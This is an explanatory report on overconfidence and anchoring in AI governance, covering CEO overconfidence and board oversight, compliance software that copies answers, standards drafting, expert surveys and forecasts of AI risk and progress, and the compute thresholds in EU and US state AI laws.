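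Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured overconfidence by looking at how chief executives handle their own stock options. Companies often pay executives in these options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Suppose a chief executive can buy 100,000 shares at $20 when the market price is $50. She can make $3 million by buying the shares and selling them immediately. If she waits and the price falls to $30, she will make only $1 million. Her salary and reputation already depend on the company, so the prudent choice is to take the money. Malmendier and Tate treated executives who kept holding such options as overconfident about their companies. They found that these executives spent more of their companies' available cash on investment, and that their acquisitions created significantly less value for shareholders.

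The measure has several weaknesses:

- An executive may hold options because she knows something good about the company that investors do not. Malmendier and Tate replied that the returns from holding on were poor, which counts against this explanation.
- Options become valuable when the share price has risen, so the measure may partly pick up companies that have recently done well.
- Some executives may wait for tax reasons, or to avoid alarming investors by selling.
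- In the terms used earlier, holding options is closest to overestimation. It does not show whether the executive gives ranges that are too narrow.

Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015), in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, used the measure to test whether a more independent board restrains overconfident CEOs. In 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act and new stock exchange rules led listed companies to appoint a majority of independent directors and a fully independent audit committee.

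The 2014 draft *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* covers about 22,000 company-years between 1992 and 2012. In one version of the analysis, the researchers classed the highest-scoring quarter of chief executives as overconfident, a method that would label a quarter of them overconfident even if none were. They also ran the analysis with the scores themselves and with a separate measure based on press coverage.

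Before the act, the overconfident executives invested more aggressively than their peers. Afterwards their investment moved closer to their industries' norms, and their companies became less risky and paid larger dividends. Their acquisitions also did better for shareholders, and their companies' profits and market value improved. *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, a related paper by Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, found that overconfident executives were more likely to provoke shareholder lawsuits, and that better governance, such as the act required, reduced this risk.

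Share prices had just crashed, which could also explain the changes, since the boldest executives had the most to cut. The best evidence against this is that the changes did not appear at companies that had overconfident chief executives but already met the new requirements before the act. Those companies had chosen independent boards themselves, though, and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

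It is also unclear which part of the reform worked. The act made executives certify their financial reports and increased the penalties for fraud, so fear of punishment may have contributed as much as independent advice. The executives' behaviour changed, but their beliefs may not have. That may be enough for a regulator, because a board that can stop a bad acquisition does not need to persuade the chief executive that it is bad.

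Boards may also have helped to create the problem by promoting overconfident executives. Banerjee, Dai and colleagues (2014), in *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection*, found that senior executives who scored as overconfident on the options measure were more likely to become chief executive. *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* presents a theoretical model in which overconfident executives are more likely to be chosen even when the board is trying to maximise the company's value. In the model, some overconfidence makes a cautious chief executive more valuable to shareholders, and the board dismisses only those with far too much or far too little.

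That level of confidence is best for shareholders. An independent director who represents an AI company's shareholders well may approve a risk the public would not accept, because most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares. At Anthropic, a trust without a financial stake can appoint most of the directors, which addresses this difference in interests more directly than independence from management does. The Sarbanes-Oxley evidence supports giving directors real power over a confident chief executive, but it comes from financial decisions at listed companies, so it does not show that directors would judge an AI model's safety well.

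It is not clear how overconfident the heads of AI companies are. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists overconfidence among the problems of the frontier AI industry, but he infers this from the type of industry, which is young and has many start-ups funded by venture capital. He also works for an AI underwriting company, which could gain from the compulsory insurance he recommends. The options measure would not help much, because executives of private companies often cannot sell their shares freely.

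To tell whether a board is overconfident, a researcher would have to compare how well its directors think they oversee AI with what the board has in place, such as a clear power to halt a release and a source of safety information other than the chief executive.

### One answer, many compliance claims

Much of what boards and regulators know about a company's safeguards comes from forms that its own employees fill in. Companies increasingly use software that links similar questions from different sets of rules, so that staff answer only once. In *The Amplifier Effect*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) examined how this linking could multiply a mistake. They inspected the code of CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE, two EU-funded platforms for small and medium-sized companies that they had helped to develop.

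When an employee answers a question, the software finds every question linked to it, directly or through a chain of links, and copies the answer and the supporting document to all of them. Kekatos and colleagues estimate the number of claims that rest on one answer as

number of claims ≈ 1 + *k* × (*F* − 1)

where *F* is the number of sets of rules and *k* is the average number of linked questions in each of the others. With four sets of rules and three links, one answer supports ten claims. They describe this as an upper bound, since the real number depends on how many links a company's system contains.

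AI proposes new links between questions, and if a person accepts them, later answers spread to more questions. On CYBER-BRIDGE, AI also drafts answers to a batch of similar questions, which the employee can accept all at once. Kekatos and colleagues worry about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. This bias is closely related to anchoring, although the suggestion here is usually "yes" or "no" rather than a number.

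Copying alone need not increase the average number of errors. Suppose an employee has a 10% chance of answering any question wrongly. If she answers ten questions separately and her errors are independent, she will make one error on average and has about a 35% chance of making none. If the software copies one answer to all ten, the average is still one error, but there is now a 10% chance that all ten are wrong. An auditor who compares the copied answers will find them consistent whether they are all right or all wrong, so they provide no more evidence than one answer, as with the panel whose members have all read the same paper.

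The chains of links can add new errors. In an example from the paper, the first question is whether a company's risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities, and the last is whether its products are free of known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. A company could truthfully answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the last, but the software would copy the "yes" from the first to the last.

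Kekatos and colleagues argue for the effect but do not measure it. They rated how exposed the designs of 13 software tools are, with their own two rated least exposed, but did not observe any users making mistakes. They also describe how to look for the effect in the records of a platform with 43 companies and 109 users, though some of the proposed signs would be ambiguous. A large share of favourable answers could mean that employees are too optimistic or that their companies comply, and employees may turn to the AI mainly for questions they find hard. The controlled test they suggest for later would be more informative, because it would show some users how far an answer will spread and check whether they answer differently.

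The platforms deal mainly with cybersecurity and data protection, but the AI Act also relies on companies' own assessments for many high-risk systems. A simple precaution would be to require a person to confirm each copied answer before it counts as evidence, at least for the most serious requirements. Confirming answers would use up some of the time the software saves, which is the main reason small companies use it.

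### How AI standards inherit their starting points

A standards committee usually starts from existing text. In the European system, an editor typically circulates a draft, often adapted from an international standard. National standards bodies send comments on particular clauses, usually with replacement wording, and the committee works through them before the national bodies vote. ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risk, builds on ISO 31000, a standard for managing risk of any kind. Developers also start from existing text when they revise their safety frameworks.

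This procedure gives every delegate the same starting point. Suppose a draft requires developers to test a model with 1,000 prompts, a figure the editor took from an older standard for simpler software. A delegate who would have chosen 10,000 on her own might ask for 2,000. She may have anchored on the draft, or she may still believe in 10,000 but have asked for a number she expects the others to accept. Delegates who have no firm view will probably not comment on the clause, which would leave the figure at 1,000.

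There are good reasons to keep inherited text, since companies may already have built their procedures around it and an old clause may embody a compromise that took years to reach. Many risk management standards also contain few numbers. ISO/IEC 23894 describes a process and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept, so an anchor is more likely to enter later, when a company fills in its own figure. Inherited wording can still narrow what a committee considers, for example by listing some kinds of harm and omitting others, but this effect differs from anchoring and the experiments on numbers do not measure it.

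No study appears to have isolated anchoring in a standards committee. Researchers could do so by giving separate groups of experienced delegates drafts that differ only in the testing clause, which would contain 1,000, 10,000 or a blank, and comparing the figures the groups agree on. Comparing first drafts with final texts would not be enough, because the final figure could be close to the first either because the draft was good or because it was a powerful anchor. Until someone runs this experiment, committees could leave such numbers blank in the first draft and ask each national body for a figure and its reasons before circulating any responses.

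## Expert estimates of AI risk and AI progress

A committee or agency that needs a probability of AI catastrophe, or a date for a new AI capability, often takes one from a survey or forecasting tournament. These estimates come from AI researchers, other specialists and superforecasters, people who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. Few of them regulate AI, but their estimates reach officials through briefing papers and can anchor the officials' judgments. The estimates depend heavily on the wording of the question, and their short track record includes large errors in both directions.

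### Two per cent or one in 30 million

The best-known source of expert estimates of AI risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the institute brought specialists and superforecasters together from June to October 2022 to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

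The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answer to the same question was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people from this sample first read ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

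Neither answer looks like a settled belief. Someone who answers 2% is saying that AI is 6,000 times as likely to wipe out humanity as lightning is to kill a given person, while someone who answers 1 in 30 million is saying it is a hundred times less likely. Yet the choice between the two could decide a policy. If a catastrophe would be a million times as bad as delay, delay is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in a million, so the 2% estimate would justify it and the 1 in 30 million estimate would not.

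Anchoring may not explain the whole gap, because the follow-up survey changed two things at once. Participants saw several tiny numbers before they answered, which acted as anchors but also showed them what a very small probability looks like. The response format changed too. People asked for a percentage tend to give whole numbers between 0 and 100, whereas X can be as large as they like. Separating the two effects would take four randomly assigned groups, one for each combination, and the organisers had results for only two.

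| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 2% | no data |
| Answer as "1 in X" | no data | 1 in 30 million |

If the examples caused the drop, people who read that lightning kills 0.0003% of us should also give tiny answers in percentages. If the "1 in X" format caused it, people should give tiny answers in that format even without examples.

Other research suggests that format matters by itself, though much less than this. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally regard a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20 people". If so, someone who wants to express "very unlikely" may need a smaller number in the second format. However, that research concerns how people read probabilities, whereas the graduates were producing them. The paper recommends giving a risk in several formats at once, which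 an agency could easily do. When an expert enters 0.1%, the form could also show "1 in 1,000" for her to confirm.

The graduates' answers do not show how much the new format would change specialists' estimates. A specialist who has already settled on 3% can convert it to about 1 in 33, and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities than most graduates. But a far smaller effect would still matter. If the new format lowered the specialists' median by a factor of only 100, their 3% would become 0.03%, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' figure. Nobody appears to have tested the format on either group.

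Katja Grace, who runs large surveys of AI researchers, defends their answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her respondents' median probability of extinction or a similar disaster from AI is at least 5%. She argues that someone who believed the probability was 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers. She adds that the "1 in X" effect has appeared only once, and that nobody knows which format produces more reliable answers.

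Her argument about whole numbers depends on respondents having a figure in mind and rounding it. If they construct one on the spot, as Rachlinski and colleagues think judges do with sentences, 5% may just be how they express "unlikely" on a scale from 0 to 100. The argument from experience is also weak, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to have thought about it. She is right, though, that there is no better reason to believe the lower figure.

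### Seventeen years or thirty-four

Grace's own surveys provide cleaner evidence about wording, because respondents are randomly assigned different versions of a question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. One question was about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of those who answered gave the probability that this would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

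Someone with consistent beliefs would describe the same curve whether asked about fixed years or fixed probabilities. But the combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-year group and after 17 years in the fixed-probability group. At 20 years, the first group's forecast was therefore below 50% and the second group's was above it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, found that wording affected the answers to every one of its prediction questions.

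One possible reason is that people who are unsure avoid extreme probabilities. A researcher with no firm view might give a 30% chance within 10 years, 40% within 20 and 60% within 50, which implies even odds after about 35 years. If asked for the number of years instead, the same researcher might say 5, 15 and 40. The numbers in the questions may also act as anchors. The surveys do not test either explanation.

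Nobody knows which wording is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight. The combined estimate was 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. This 13-year shift followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and is smaller than the 17-year gap between the estimates from the two wordings. But because both surveys used the same mixture of wordings, an official can put more trust in the change than in either date.

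An even larger gap appeared when the survey asked about occupations instead of tasks. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply by 2116, almost 70 years after they could do every *task*. This is strange, because occupations seem to consist of tasks. Before answering, the people asked about occupations considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may have reminded them of obstacles that people asked about tasks did not consider. Some of the gap could also reflect fears of war or collapse, because only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the cause.

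AI Impacts regards its extinction figures as robust because the median was 5% or 10% however the question was worded. In 2023, however, researchers gave a median of 5% when asked whether AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, but 10% when the question specified that humans' inability to control AI would be the cause. The second outcome is one case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The second question may have drawn higher estimates because a specific scenario is easier to imagine.

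### Forecasts about other forecasters

Survey designers can misread their own results. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It asked panellists to estimate what share of the panel would say in 2030 that "rapid" described AI progress better than "moderate" or "slow". In the "rapid" scenario, AI would outperform any human software engineer and complete years of research in days or weeks. The average estimate for "rapid" was 23%, but the institute first reported this as the probability that the average expert gave to rapid progress by 2030. Readers noticed the mistake and the institute corrected its report, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records.

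The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it does not, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best estimate of the share is

0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5%

A colleague who gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects nobody to choose "rapid" by mistake, also arrives at 22.5% (0.25 × 90%). An answer of about 23% therefore fits either belief. Some panellists may also have misread the question.

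The institute had a good reason for the wording. It can score the forecasts in 2030 by counting the panel's votes, even though people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. Asking for the expert's own probability as well would have taken one more question.

A precise definition can also exclude events that a reader would expect it to cover. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. An official who had seen only the headline figure could reasonably have thought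 that the forecast event had happened.

### Four surprises or one

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The institute singles out four results on AI benchmarks. Three were scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

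| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures seem to show gross overconfidence, at least among the superforecasters. If the four outcomes were independent, the probability that all of them would happen was

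0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 0.003%. But the outcomes were not independent, because all four depended on how fast the same kind of AI model improved. In the extreme case, where they move together perfectly, all four happen whenever the least likely one does, and the joint probability is 2.3%. The superforecasters' real joint probability lay somewhere between these limits. For the specialists, the limits are 0.2% and 8.6%. (Both calculations treat a group's figures as if one person had given them, so they are only approximate.)

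How much the misses prove depends heavily on whether the four outcomes were independent. A forecaster with suitably wide ranges might have given the four outcomes together a 20% chance. In that case, the outcomes would favour overconfidence over good calibration by more than 6,000 to 1 if they were independent, but by only about 9 to 1 (20 / 2.3) if they moved together. At 9 to 1, someone who started out undecided would put a 90% chance on the superforecasters being overconfident and a 10% chance on their being well calibrated but unlucky. These four results also stand out partly because they were surprising, and an occasional surprise is normal among 38 questions.

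The superforecasters were most likely overprecise only about the pace of improvement in language models. General advice to be less certain would have worsened their forecasts on many of the tournament's other questions, which concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

The forecasters expected clean technology to advance much faster than it did, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and specialists 600,000.

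Specialists in both AI and clean technology expected more progress in their fields than the superforecasters did. As a result, their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on the AI benchmarks but less accurate on clean technology. The AI specialists may therefore have done better on the benchmarks partly because specialists tend to expect progress in their own field, as well as because of their knowledge. Across all the short-term questions, specialists forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters.

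Neither group did well against simple rules. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or events that did not happen. Still, a trend line takes little work to draw, so an agency that commissions a forecast could draw one first and ask its experts to justify any departure from it. This would give the experts an anchor unless they had already written down their own figures.

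### Who is right about extinction

The participants' accuracy so far does not help officials choose between the two groups' estimates of 3% and 0.38%. The institute divided the participants by their accuracy on the short-term questions and found correlations close to zero between accuracy and views on long-term risks. This was a weak test of judgement about AI, because the 38 questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and carbon capture. A link could still emerge when more questions resolve in 2030.

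The tournament also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that, among superforecasters, the fifth who were best at this put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among specialists, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who predict others' forecasts well probably understand their opponents' arguments best, and that these people conclude the risk is low.

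People often assume that others think as they do, which could be a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 1%, so anyone who believed 1% and assumed that the superforecasters agreed would have predicted their median exactly without understanding any of the arguments, while someone who believed 30% and made the same assumption would have predicted it badly.

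Karger and colleagues report that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The two groups' median estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of eight, so at least one is far from correct, and a regulator who averaged them would get a midpoint without learning which is closer to the truth.

### The panel nine months later

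In spring 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Of these, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

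This stability could be due to self-anchoring, as in the Sydney experiment on task times. But one point on this scale separates electricity from agriculture, so people could change their minds considerably and still count among the 74%. There may also have been little news about 2040 in those nine months, in which case most people were right not to change their estimates much.

The institute could test for anchoring by reminding a random half of the panel of their old answers. If those people revised their estimates less than the rest, the old answers would be acting as anchors. Another sign would be a long series of revisions in the same direction, though two rounds are too few to show this. A forecaster who takes full account of the news should not be able to predict which way she will revise next, so a panel that raises its estimate every time is probably reacting too slowly.

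### Overtaken in less than three weeks

The same survey asked how long a task AI could handle by the end of 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks this and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Researchers estimate how long a human expert would need for each of a set of tasks, then fit a curve that relates this time to a model's chance of success. The model's "80% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success.

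When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

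The experts' forecast is close to what they would have got by extrapolating the older trend. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At one doubling every six and a half months, 1.5 hours would have grown to about 3.7 hours by the end of December. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, which would have produced 6.4 hours. Extending a trend beat most forecasters in the tournament, but forecasters who use this method still have to choose which trend to extend.

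METR's November update leaves little doubt that the panel's medians were too low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that progress is fast and becoming harder to measure, and Newsroom America says some capabilities are still growing exponentially. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every four months after May, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of December, more than three times the panel's forecasts. Even if it doubled only every seven months, it would have passed 3.5 hours by the end of June.

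Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a similar mistake despite knowing the data well. In January 2026 she forecast that the 50% horizon, then about 5 hours, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for a new Anthropic model was about 12 hours. Measured in doublings, more than half of the growth she had expected for the year had happened in less than two months. Her case is not clear-cut, though, because the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

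Forecasts of this kind are also hard to score because the measure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 3.1 hours for Mythos could be anything from 1.3 to 7.1. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The pace of change is therefore a better test of the panel than the exact number of hours.

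Some groups have forecast AI progress well. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* later found that the respondents' median forecasts on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. The respondents were forecasting only a year ahead, whereas the tournament's participants had forecast up to three years ahead. Half of the survey's respondents also expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030. A group that always expects fast progress will score well in a fast year, so one year of accurate forecasts does not show that its members are better judges.

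### A threshold that AI crossed early

Errors in forecasting AI progress carry over into estimates of AI risk. In its survey on major risks, the institute asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. If these are the only two scenarios, an expert who accepts those figures and gives rapid progress a 10% chance should put the overall risk at 2.8%, and one who gives it a 50% chance should put it at 6%. An expert who judges the risk in both scenarios correctly can therefore still understate the overall risk by about half if she underestimates the chance of rapid progress.

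In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do that until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

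The experts' two risk estimates are consistent with their belief that the threshold was far off. An overall risk of 0.3% has to be an average of the risk with the capability and the risk without it. If *p* is the probability that AI has the capability in time, then

*p* × 1.5% ≤ 0.3%, so *p* ≤ 20%

Once AI had crossed the threshold, an expert who stood by her earlier answers should have raised her risk estimate fivefold. But she could also have decided that the test was a weaker sign of danger than she had thought, especially if she had assumed, before o3 matched the virologists, that only a far more powerful AI could.

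A later survey weakly suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about an outbreak in 2028, and the median estimate was again 0.3%. The respondents and the definition differed from those in the earlier study, so the results are only roughly comparable.

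Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to predict the result of a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates the use of AI in biology. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the AI models of mid-2025. The forecasters predicted how many would complete all three of the most important tasks.

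| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters had expected too much of AI. The percentages imply that only about five people succeeded without AI and four with it. A trial that small cannot rule out a modest benefit, but a true success rate of 27% would almost never produce so few successes. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, possibly because experts forget how hard a familiar technique is to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, so the difference could be due to chance.

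After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. In the tournament, estimates had not converged after four months of argument. The forecasters in this study saw each other's estimates as well as the trial's result, so it is not certain which of the two made their estimates converge.

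The two studies suggest that experts can underestimate how well AI will score on a test and overestimate what people will achieve with its help. A regulator worried about epidemics would do well to ask experts what novices will manage to do in a laboratory with the model's help, and then to fund a trial that checks their answers. It would learn little from asking only when AI will pass a virology test.

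## Fixed numbers in AI rules

A number written into law can stay there for years, even though forecasts of AI progress can go out of date within weeks. The best-known examples in AI law are compute thresholds, which trigger legal duties for a model if its training used more than a set amount of computation. In 2023, the EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations and a US executive order used 10²⁶. Both numbers are still in use. Nobody has tested directly whether anchoring explains why they have lasted. On present evidence, other explanations fit the US number better, but none fully explains the EU one.

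An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, give a formula that developers can use before training starts:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on. Training a small model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold.

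### From an executive order to two state laws

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold was to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own criteria. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the threshold was meant to catch future models, since no known model had reached it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

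By then, state bills were already using the number. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs. According to a California Assembly analysis, a new state body would have set its own number under the bill from 2027. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which did become law, has no cost test but keeps 10²⁶ and the executive order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

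New York's RAISE Act also began with both tests. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version covers the same models as California's law. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

California's legislators said they wanted a high threshold so they could follow the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They did not explain in their published findings why they chose 10²⁶ over 10²⁵ or 10²⁷.

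### The European number

The European Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) describes how legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations and used computation to identify the riskiest ones. In *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, they called computation "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and described the cutoff they chose as an "initial threshold", to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improved.

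The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* adds that the threshold should single out the most advanced models, and that reaching it cost tens of millions of euros. Neither document explains the choice of 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues think legislators probably wanted to capture models that matched the best ones at the time. That is plausible, because Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, then the leading model, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

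The Commission justified a lower number much more fully. In guidelines published in July 2025, it used 10²³ operations to help decide which models count as general-purpose at all. It said that developers typically use about this much computation to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts analysed eight reference models, including the small model described earlier, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train. Readers can therefore check the reasoning behind the 10²³ figure.

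### What the thresholds capture now

Training computation became a popular measure because larger training runs reliably produced models that were better at predicting text. The link between training computation and capability has since weakened. Better algorithms and data now achieve the same capability with less training computation. "Reasoning" models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, also do more computation each time they answer a question. This extra computation may let them solve harder problems, but it does not count towards a training threshold.

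These changes and the growth of training runs pull a fixed threshold in opposite directions. Suppose that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability every year, while the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range that Erben and colleagues report. After three years:

- A regulator who wants to cover every model with the capability that once took 10²⁵ operations should lower the threshold to 10²⁵ / 2³, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴.
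- A regulator who wants to cover only models as close to the frontier as before should raise it to 10²⁵ × 4.5³, or about 9 × 10²⁶.

The two answers differ by a factor of about 700, so whether a threshold is out of date depends on its purpose. The Commission's stated purpose is to single out the most advanced models, which implies a higher threshold.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ operations and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. It estimated that only two had exceeded 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶). Some models on the list had no estimate, and developers have released many more since, so these counts are now too low. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more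 than 200 by 2030.

The number of models covered matters because regulators have limited staff. The EU unit that evaluates these models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each model on the mid-2025 list. Erben and colleagues recommended focusing on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and raising the threshold to 10²⁶.

### Who can change the numbers

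| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it | Changed by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission, by delegated act | Apparently not |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department | Apparently not |

A delegated act lets the Commission change a detail of a law without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It has discussed an update for more than a year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that in July 2025 the Commission planned to brief governments on an update that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the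 threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April. Legislators amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the threshold is still 10²⁵ in the version of 27 July.

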